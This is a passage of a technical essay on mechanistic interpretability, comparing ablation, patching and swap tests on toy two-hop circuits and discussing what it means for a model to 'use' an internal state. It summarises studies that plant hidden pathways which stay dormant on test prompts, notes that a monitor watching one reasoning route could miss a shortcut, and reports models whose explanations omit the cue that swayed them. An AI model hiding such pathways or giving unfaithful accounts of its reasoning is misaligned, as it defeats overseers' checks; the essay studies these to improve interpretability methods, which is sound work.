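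The first-hop edit can distinguish them if both copies get the state from the fact we edited. In circuit 5 the edit changes both copies and leaves "Austin" with a logit of 0, whereas in circuit 4 the shortcut still gives "Austin" a logit of 2. "Sacramento" wins in both circuits, so a study that recorded only answers would miss the difference.

Joint ablation is the other way to show that circuit 5 depends on the bridge. Ablating either copy alone doesn't change the answer, but ablating both leaves only the default guess. We first have to know where the second copy is, and a search for dormant backups might not find it. Gong and colleagues score a component by how much its ablation effect grows after another component is removed. In circuit 5, the copy worth 2 contributes 2 whether or not we remove the other, so its score is zero. An ordinary ablation that records logits would find this copy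 because it was never dormant. If we record only the winning answer, circuit 5 looks like an OR gate, so the one-at-a-time searches that Chen and colleagues studied could leave out either copy.

In real networks, ablating components together can have a quite different effect from ablating them separately. Khemais found that ablating one attention head in a small transformer made it decode symbols that were not in code, in 93% of cases. Ablating the same head together with the MLP in its layer made the network fail to decode symbols that were in code, in 97.7% of cases. An additive model could not predict that reversal from the head's effect alone. One known reason for such interactions is that the MLP takes the head's output as input, so removing the head changes what the MLP does. Across 39 ablations in five networks, the larger the interaction between components, the less often an additive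 model predicted the ablated network's answers (a rank correlation of −0.83). A cut-off for "too much interaction" seemed clear on the first 14 ablations but did not hold on the other 25.

### A bridge whose content does not matter

Circuit 6 reverses the pattern of circuit 4. The shortcut supplies the answer, but only if the site contains some state. Emptying the site disables the shortcut, but replacing Texas with California does not, so the model still answers "Austin". The site is therefore necessary for the answer, but it doesn't matter which state it holds.

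The verdicts on circuits 4 and 6 also depend on the kind of ablation. If we resample by writing in the state from the Oakland question, circuit 4 stops outputting "Austin" and circuit 6 still outputs it. If we empty the site instead, circuit 4 still outputs "Austin" and circuit 6 stops. Writing in an average over many states could have either effect in circuit 6, depending on whether the average still counts as a state.

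Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a way to measure this kind of dependence. They define the interaction between a component and the rest of the model by comparing four runs. Using present and absent routes, the calculation for the logit of "Austin" is:

interaction = both present − bridge only − shortcut only + neither

The interaction is 5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 0 for circuit 4, because the two routes add, and 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3 for circuit 6, because neither part works without the other. Noising provably measures a component's own effect plus the interaction, while denoising leaves the interaction out. In circuit 6, removing the state while the shortcut is present lowers the score for "Austin" by 3, but restoring the state while the shortcut is absent doesn't raise it.

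Interactions are often large in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by their effects under noising and under denoising. The two rankings were almost identical in GPT-2 small (rank correlation 0.996) on a grammar task where the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on a version of the Mary and John task with less similar prompts. The low correlation shows that heads depend on one another, but not that any head works like the gate in circuit 6.

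Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compare wrong content with absence more directly. They apply a swap and a zero ablation to the same component and measure how each changes Y, the gap between the logits of the right answer and a stated wrong one:

δ = (E[(Y − Y_swap)²] − E[(Y − Y_zero)²]) / 2Var(Y)

E is an average over pairs of prompts, and Var(Y) is the variance of the gap across prompts. A positive δ means the wrong content does more harm than no content, and a negative δ means the reverse. If we use "Sacramento" as the wrong answer, the swap changes Y by 6 in circuit 1 and the ablation changes it by 3, so δ is positive. In circuit 6 the changes are 0 and 3, so δ is negative.

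This result depends on the choice of wrong answer. If the wrong answer is "Chicago", both interventions change Y by 3 in circuit 1, and δ is zero even though the circuit depends entirely on the bridge. For a bridge, the stated wrong answer should be the one that the swap predicts.

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on single facts, intervening at the last token. The first layer's MLP had a δ of 0.103, with a swap score 2.31 times its ablation score, while late MLPs had near-zero or negative δ. The late MLPs are the closest match to circuit 6, but a negative δ could also occur because a vector of zeros disrupts the network.

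A positive value does not show which content matters. The swap score of the first MLP fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when the two prompts asked for the same kind of fact, but only to 0.172 when they shared a subject, so the MLP seemed to carry mainly the kind of fact requested. A bridge site with a positive δ would need a similar check, because the content that matters could be the request for a capital rather than the state.

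### A route that only the intervention opens

Circuits 3 and 7 give the same winning answer in every test, so a study that recorded only answers could not distinguish them, but their logits respond differently to the interventions. In circuit 3, ablating the bridge lowers "Austin" by 2, and the natural swap raises "Sacramento" by 2. In circuit 7, neither intervention changes anything. Gradually increasing the strength of California would also distinguish the circuits, because "Sacramento" would rise steadily in circuit 3 but jump from 0 to 4 in circuit 7 when the extra route opened.

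In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built counterparts of circuit 7 in four pretrained models, with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters, by adding hidden pathways. Each pathway responds to activity along a chosen direction only when that activity exceeds its highest value on any of their test prompts, so the models behaved normally on those prompts. After each intervention, they switched the added pathways off to see whether the result had depended on them.

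DAS, which learns its swaps, readily found the planted pathways when Liu and Chen trained it on a task where the model had to choose "he" or "she". With the three more visible kinds of pathway present, 81% to 100% of its successful swaps got more than half of their margin from the planted pathways.

Checking whether the altered vector looks normal did not solve the problem. On the pronoun task, successful interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to produce vectors closer to natural ones than other successful interventions did. Liu and Chen had more success with a test on later layers. They kept each later neuron within its normal range for cases where the model gives the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test worked well when single neurons left their usual range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of neurons was unusual.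 It would also reject the oversized swap in circuit 3, since "Sacramento" would fall from 4 to 2. Rejecting the swap is reasonable, but it does not show that circuit 3's bridge route is normally closed.

In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions thought to carry the real signal, and about 30% of its successes on a grammar task at the last token then relied on such neurons. They designed this search to expose false successes, so the 30% is not an estimate of how often ordinary experiments go wrong. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia may miss pathways that use unusual combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range.

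An intervention can also produce an unnatural state while keeping each value within its normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which all of a network's natural states lie within a circle. Suppose the circle has radius 1, the source is at (1, 0) and the base is at (0, 1). Copying only the first coordinate from the source gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so never occurs naturally. If the extra route in circuit 7 opened at a distance of 1.2, this swap would open it.

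Grant and colleagues point out that moving a representation outside its normal range is often harmless, because the change may not affect later layers. Whether it matters also depends on the claim being tested, as with dormant pathways.

### When different questions use different circuits

So far each circuit has stood for a whole model. A real model could use one circuit for some questions and another for others, and an average would hide this. Suppose that a model uses circuit 1 for 60 of 100 questions and circuit 2 for the other 40. It loses 60 answers under ablation, and natural swaps and first-hop edits each redirect 60. The model depends on the bridge completely for 60 questions and not at all for 40, so a report that it is "60% dependent on the bridge" would not describe how it answers any of them.

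A very different dataset could have the same averages, with 20 questions using circuit 1, 40 using circuit 4 and 40 using circuit 6. Ablation would lose the right answer on the 60 questions that use circuits 1 and 6. Natural swaps and first-hop edits would both redirect the answer on the 60 questions that use circuits 1 and 4. Unedited agreement is 100% in both datasets. The average drop in the logit of the right answer is 1.8 in the first dataset and 3 in the second, but the answers alone would not distinguish the two.

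Comparing the results question by question separates them at once:

| Result for the same question | Circuits 1 and 2 | Circuits 1, 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation loses the answer and the swap redirects it | 60 | 20 |
| Only the ablation changes the answer | 0 | 40 |
| Only the swap changes the answer | 0 | 40 |
| Neither changes the answer | 40 | 0 |

One swap per question is not enough to show that the groups are stable. The mixture of circuits 1 and 2 would produce 60 successes in a single round, but a circuit in which every question had a 60% chance of following a swap, depending on the source, would also produce about 60. Repeating the test with ten different sources would distinguish the two cases. In the mixture, 60 questions would follow all ten swaps and 40 would follow none. If every question had an independent 60% chance on each swap, most would follow between four and eight,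 and fewer than one in a hundred would follow all ten.

The method that Pîslar and colleagues use to divide inputs among algorithms would also find the two groups if it required perfect faithfulness. In the mixture of circuits 1 and 2, whether a swap succeeds depends only on the base. A pair of circuit 1 questions therefore scores 1, a mixed pair scores 0.5 and a pair of circuit 2 questions scores 0. If we add m shortcut questions to the 60 bridge questions, the group's average score is 60/(60 + m). If the method required only 80% faithfulness, the bridge group could include up to about 15 shortcut questions, which is a good reason to report the individual results as well as the groups.

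*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), a companion to the paper with the theorem, shows how much individual results can vary in a pretrained model. Khemais tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five versions of the Mary and John task, each with a different pair of names. For each version, a search chose six components that, when patched, made the model's output on one prompt resemble its output on the same prompt with the names' roles reversed. Only one attention head appeared in all five sets, and 16 of the 18 components found appeared in three sets or fewer.

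Khemais then set all six components to zero and measured how much of the difference between the two prompts' scores remained. Between 17% and 40% remained for four pairs of names, but 76% remained for Anna and Mike, even though patching the same six components had reproduced the full effect. The average over the five pairs is 36%, which is reasonably close to the results for most pairs but far from the result for Anna and Mike. Five pairs are too few to show whether the Anna and Mike sentences belong to a group that the model handles differently.

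## What the word "used" should require

Two researchers can agree about everything in a network, including every logit, and still disagree about whether the model uses the bridge. In circuit 4, Texas supplies 3 of the 5 points behind "Austin", but the model would give the same answer without it, so one researcher could say that the model uses Texas and the other could deny it.

The same problem arises in other fields. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four properties an internal state may have: it carries information, the information is relevant to a task, later stages can read its format, and later stages use it. The retina's output, for example, carries an object's identity in a form that a linear readout cannot recover. A readable bridge has the first three properties, and the dispute is about whether it has the fourth.

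Baker and colleagues describe two requirements that some neuroscientists apply together. Changing the neural activity should alter what a subject perceives, and preventing it should impair perception. The fusiform face area, a brain region, meets both. Stimulating it electrically produces face-like percepts, and damaging it impairs face recognition but not other visual abilities. In a model with a shortcut, a bridge can meet one requirement without the other, so we have to decide which one a representation must meet to count as used.

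### Use as necessity

One view is that a model uses only what it needs:

1. If a model uses a state to reach an answer, the answer depends on that state.
2. If the answer depends on the state, removing the state changes the answer.
3. The model still answers "Austin" when a researcher removes Texas.
4. So the model did not use Texas.

Premise 2 fails when there is a redundant route. The view is attractive because a part that we can delete without consequence seems idle, but in a case of preemption the argument implies that the Texas route was unused, although that route alone carried the answer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes the same point, concluding that necessity is always relative to the interventions and contexts tested.

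A defender of the view can reply that we should measure the answer's score, which may fall even when the answer stays the same. This works when the routes' contributions add together, as in circuit 4. It fails in a case Mueller describes, where two neurons feed a later component whose response levels off. Suppose each neuron adds 4 to z, and the component's activation is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With both neurons present, the activation is 0.9997. Removing both lowers it to 0.5, but removing either one lowers it only to 0.982, so each neuron looks almost irrelevant on its own, even on a continuous scale.

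The better reply is to test whether the representation is necessary when the other routes are held fixed or removed. This still ties use to dependence, but the result depends on which other routes the researcher knows about.

### Use as the ability to redirect

A second view requires only that the answer follow a changed bridge:

1. If replacing Texas with California changes the answer to "Sacramento", later layers respond to which state the site holds.
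2. The replacement does change the answer to "Sacramento".
3. If later layers respond to what a site holds, the model uses what the site holds.
4. So the model uses the bridge.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) defends a similar but broader test, which a state passes if intervening on it degrades or otherwise changes the related behaviour. The paper's example is Othello-GPT, a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations. They then added a vector that changed one tile from "yours" to "mine" and checked how the predicted moves changed.

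The objection is to premise 3, because an intervention can make a model use a pathway that it did not use without the intervention. If a swap activates a dormant pathway, the model will produce "Sacramento" and the result will seem to confirm the hypothesis. This is a practical concern because Grant and colleagues found that many intervention methods often produce representations unlike the model's natural ones.

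Supporters of the view can restrict the test to states the network produced at the same site on another question, copied whole and at ordinary strength. That excludes many artificial routes, but a swap that meets these conditions can still mislead. Suppose the later layers learned to look up the capital of California from the bridge, but never learned to do so for Texas. On the Dallas question, the model answers "Austin" through a memorised link that adds 2 to that answer's score. Writing California into the Dallas run adds 3 to the score of "Sacramento", so the model gives that answer instead, although Texas contributed nothing to "Austin" on the original run. Writing Texas into the Oakland run would reveal the problem, because the score of "Austin" would not rise. Redirection shows how later layers respond to the new bridge, so we need a separate test to learn how they used the original,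 if at all.

### Use as mediation on the actual run

The third view treats use as mediation, meaning that the city affects the answer by way of the bridge:

1. "The model used Texas" describes a chain of events on one run. Dallas set the state at the site, later layers looked up that state's capital, and the lookup supported "Austin".
2. No single test covers the whole chain, but several tests together can.
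3. If the bridge passes those tests, and rivals such as a shortcut can't explain the results, the model used the bridge on that run.

Some philosophical accounts also tie representation to causal role. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023. One is that the model uses the information in a state to perform its task, which the paper takes to mean that representations are causes of the model's behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) goes further and suggests that, at least in some cases, a state's causal role in a suitable abstract model captures its content. A vector would then represent Texas because it serves as the bridge in the two-hop algorithm.

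Testing the first link in the chain requires an outcome other than the final answer. Mueller illustrates this with Pythia-70M, a small open model that can continue a numbered list. An earlier study had found a feature that promotes the next item but not the features that feed it, because its search kept only features that affected the output. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the outcome and found detectors for particular numbers, which fed detectors for sequences of numbers, which fed detectors for increasing sequences. The corresponding test for a bridge is whether changing the city changes the state at the site, whether or not the answer changes.

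Testing each link separately is not enough, because the first variable can affect the middle one, and the middle one can affect the last, without the first affecting the last. Mueller cites conditions that rule this out, including that every path from the first variable to the last runs through the middle one, which a shortcut would violate. An interchange intervention tests the chain more directly, because it gives the site the state it would have held if the question had named Oakland and leaves the rest of the input unchanged.

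The main objection to this view is that it assumes a causal structure and then finds evidence for it. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows how this can become circular. If we are free to choose what counts as an intervention on a variable, almost any representation can qualify as causal. For example, if a researcher counts an edit as "setting the bridge to California" only when the model then answers "Sacramento", the two-hop hypothesis can't fail the test.

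To avoid this, the researcher can define the edit without reference to its outcome, for instance as copying the vector that the site holds on questions about Californian cities. The researcher can also test the same data against a model with a shortcut. The conclusion still depends on which variables the researcher thought to include, but others can see and dispute that choice. Of the three views, mediation is closest to what people mean when they say that a model reasoned through Texas. It also requires the most evidence, much of which is the evidence needed for the other two views.

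### Can patching show that the model needed a state?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that patching cannot establish necessity. They rely on Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has three rungs: association (whether A and B occur together), intervention (whether changing A changes B), and counterfactual (whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case).

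Joshi and colleagues place patching on the second rung. If h is the state at a site, h̃ its replacement and x a prompt, a patching experiment shows that

average of P(answer | h set to h̃, x) ≠ average of P(answer | x)

where the averages run over prompts. They conclude that patching identifies only a "sufficient (but not necessary) control handle". "Sufficient" has a weak sense here, since an edit that merely garbles the answers would also satisfy the inequality. Necessity is a claim about a particular prompt x₀:

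y_{h←0}(x₀) ≠ y(x₀)

The left side is the answer the model would have given to x₀ with the state set to zero, and the right side is the answer it gave.

Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual claim of this kind requires three steps. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The first step, abduction, is to infer the hidden factors that led to this output. The second, action, is to replace the layer-5 activation with the one from "The Colosseum is in". The third, prediction, is to compute the new output with the hidden factors held fixed. They argue that ordinary patching performs only the action step, because it lacks a structural model for the other two.

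A language model with fixed weights, a fixed prompt and a rule of always choosing the top-scoring token has no such hidden factors, unlike a patient in a medical study. Its equations are the structural model, and running the same prompt again reproduces the same activations. If the model samples its answers, the researcher can reuse the same random numbers. Rerunning the Dallas question with a zero at the site therefore gives the left side of the inequality exactly. Mueller, a co-author of the 2026 paper, had written in 2024 that counterfactuals are "easy to obtain" in neural networks. Patching and counterfactual conditioning coincide for a stated vector on a stated prompt in a deterministic network, although Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when the two coincide in transformers.

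The argument still holds against relying on averages, which can hide changes in opposite directions, and against calling a patched component *the* mechanism, since other components might have had the same effect. When rerunning the network, the researcher must also choose what replaces the state and what to hold fixed. Suppose the Texas route adds 3 to the score for "Austin", a backup adds 2.5 only when the Texas route is inactive, and the default guess, "Chicago", has a score of 1.

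- If we empty the site and let the backup respond, the model answers "Austin".
- If we empty the site and hold the backup at its ordinary value of zero, the model answers "Chicago".
- If we write California into the site, the bridge route is not silent, so the backup does not respond and the model answers "Sacramento".

All three results are exact, and each applies to a different counterfactual question. The claim "the model needed Texas" is false for the first question and true for the other two.

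Joshi and colleagues also examined how researchers word their claims. Language models rated 186 claims from 50 papers, and roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. In a check of 43 claims against the original papers, 84% of the ratings needed no correction. The estimate of roughly half depends on reading ordinary verbs such as "encodes" strictly and on treating patching as interventional evidence. If patches on individual prompts counted as counterfactual evidence, the gap between claims and evidence would probably be smaller.

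### Stating the assumptions

Studying the network can't settle these choices, so researchers have to state them. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in a position paper that stating them should be a standard requirement for causal claims about model internals, as it is in econometrics. They focus on identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect supports a causal claim. One such assumption is that a patch did not activate a dormant pathway, and measuring a large patching effect does not test it.

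Their protocol has five requirements:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion would change without it, or name a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

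A study of bridges might have to assume that the site holds the state but not the city, that the copied activation does not contain the final answer, and that the researchers found every copy of the bridge.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers on four kinds of method. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part, and none included a test that could have refuted an assumption. Five papers treated a score, such as an ablation effect, as support for a causal claim without stating what would justify doing so, and three more did this in part.

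A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no dedicated assumptions section. It found the same reliance on scores in 19 or 26 papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between two coders. The missing sections are weak evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an assumptions section would be in the main text. The smaller audit covered the main text, but only one person coded it and the papers were not a random sample. The audits therefore suggest that the omission is common, but they don't measure how common it is.

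Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. They also exempt researchers who describe their work as engineering and avoid causal language.

### Deciding in advance what would refute the claim

A stricter proposal is for researchers to commit, before they see the test data, to what result would refute their claim. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applied this to the explanations models give for their own answers. Each prompt said that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet three of the four models tested attributed their answer to the cue in at most 1.8% of explanations. The experiments tested whether the computation behind an explanation still depended on which option the cue had named.

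Eftekharizadeh compared each intervention with a control built by the same procedure but without the identity of the variable:

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀)

Here Δ(I_C) is the effect of intervening on the cue's identity and Δ(I₀) is the effect of the control. In the most promising case, a learned direction recovered the cue with an R² of 0.95. In all three repetitions, intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted to shuffled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the cue had named, and comparison with the random direction alone would not have shown this.

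The equivalent control for a bridge is to shuffle the state labels across questions, fit a "Texas" direction to the shuffled data and ablate it. If this lowers support for "Austin" about as much as ablating the real direction did, the result for the real direction is not evidence about Texas. The researcher should also compare the sizes of the two edits, since ablating directions of equal length can change the activations by different amounts.

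Eftekharizadeh's other rules prevent researchers from searching for favourable results. The researcher must choose the site by measuring what it represents, not by testing whether the intervention works there, then fix the method and run it once on held-out data. The researcher also may not keep strengthening the intervention until the answer changes. Choosing the site this way can be a problem for bridges, because the most readable copy of a bridge may come too late in the network to affect the answer, as may have happened with depth in the bracket-sequence networks.

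Failing a control shows only that use is "not established", because the model may use the variable at another site or in another form. Passing is not conclusive either. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the edits being compared differed in size, and changing the cue also changed whether the cue agreed with the answer. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass with both alternative explanations and did not revise the criterion afterwards.

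### When control is enough

For some purposes, researchers do not need to know which route the model took. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 argument by Nanda and others that researchers should judge their methods by results on tasks chosen to stand in for an ultimate goal. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that a feature can remain useful for control even if the account of its mechanism is wrong. If the aim is only to make a model answer for California, the swap may work through a dormant pathway, as long as it works on new prompts, beats simpler methods and leaves other abilities intact.

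Joshi and colleagues reply that success on chosen tasks does not show when a method will stop working. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that fail when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. This is a good reason to investigate the mechanism when a failure would be serious, but wide testing may be enough otherwise.

For other purposes, control is the wrong standard. A developer who wants to detect a certain line of reasoning by watching for its bridge needs to know that the model can't reach the same answer without that bridge. A successful swap doesn't show this, because the model might also have a shortcut that the monitor would miss.

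### Five words to replace "used"

Researchers could avoid much of this dispute by naming the property they tested. Eftekharizadeh separates variables that are present, attributed, perturbable and causally used, and Lamsiyah and colleagues list weaker and stronger evidence for different claims about features. For a bridge, five terms cover the main cases:

| Term | What it claims | Minimum tests | Refuting result |
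|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | A stated method can recover the bridge from the site | Apply the readout to held-out questions, and compare it with shuffled labels | The readout does no better than with shuffled labels |
| Able to redirect | A different bridge at the site changes the answer to match | Swap natural states between questions with different second hops, and compare with unrelated swaps | The predicted answer is no more common than after unrelated swaps |
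| Contributing | The bridge's content supported the answer on the ordinary run | Try both a neutral value and another bridge, with backups held at their ordinary values, and measure the answer's score | Either replacement lowers the score no more than a size-matched control |
| Needed | Without this bridge, the model would have answered differently | Make the same two replacements on each question, and let all later components respond | The answer survives either replacement |
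| Sole route | The model has no other way to reach the answer | Replace all known copies together while preserving the subject, then search for backups | The answer keeps more support than a default guess would have |

"Contributing" and "needed" require two replacements because either replacement alone can mislead, as happened in circuits 4 and 6. By these definitions, Texas contributes to the answer in circuit 4 without being needed. In circuit 6, Texas in particular neither contributes nor is needed.

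The terms can't be ranked so that each one implies those below it. A weak bridge can contribute to the answer without being able to redirect it. In the model that could look up only California's capital, an intervention at the site can redirect the answer even though the representation of Texas contributes nothing.

The test for "contributing" can also miss a bridge when two routes feed a component whose output has levelled off, as in Mueller's example. If the score barely changes, the researcher should repeat the test with the other known routes removed, and check that the components that read the bridge were also active on the ordinary run.

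A full claim gives the site, the replacements, what the researcher held fixed and the questions. For example, a study might report that the representation of the state at the city's name after layer 10 was needed for 60 of 100 questions about Texan cities, whether it was replaced with an average over states or with California, and with all later components free to respond. Another researcher could check that claim by running the same prompts. "Sole route" is harder to establish, because nobody can test every combination of components in a large model. A study can usually report only that it found no other route, and list the places and combinations it searched.
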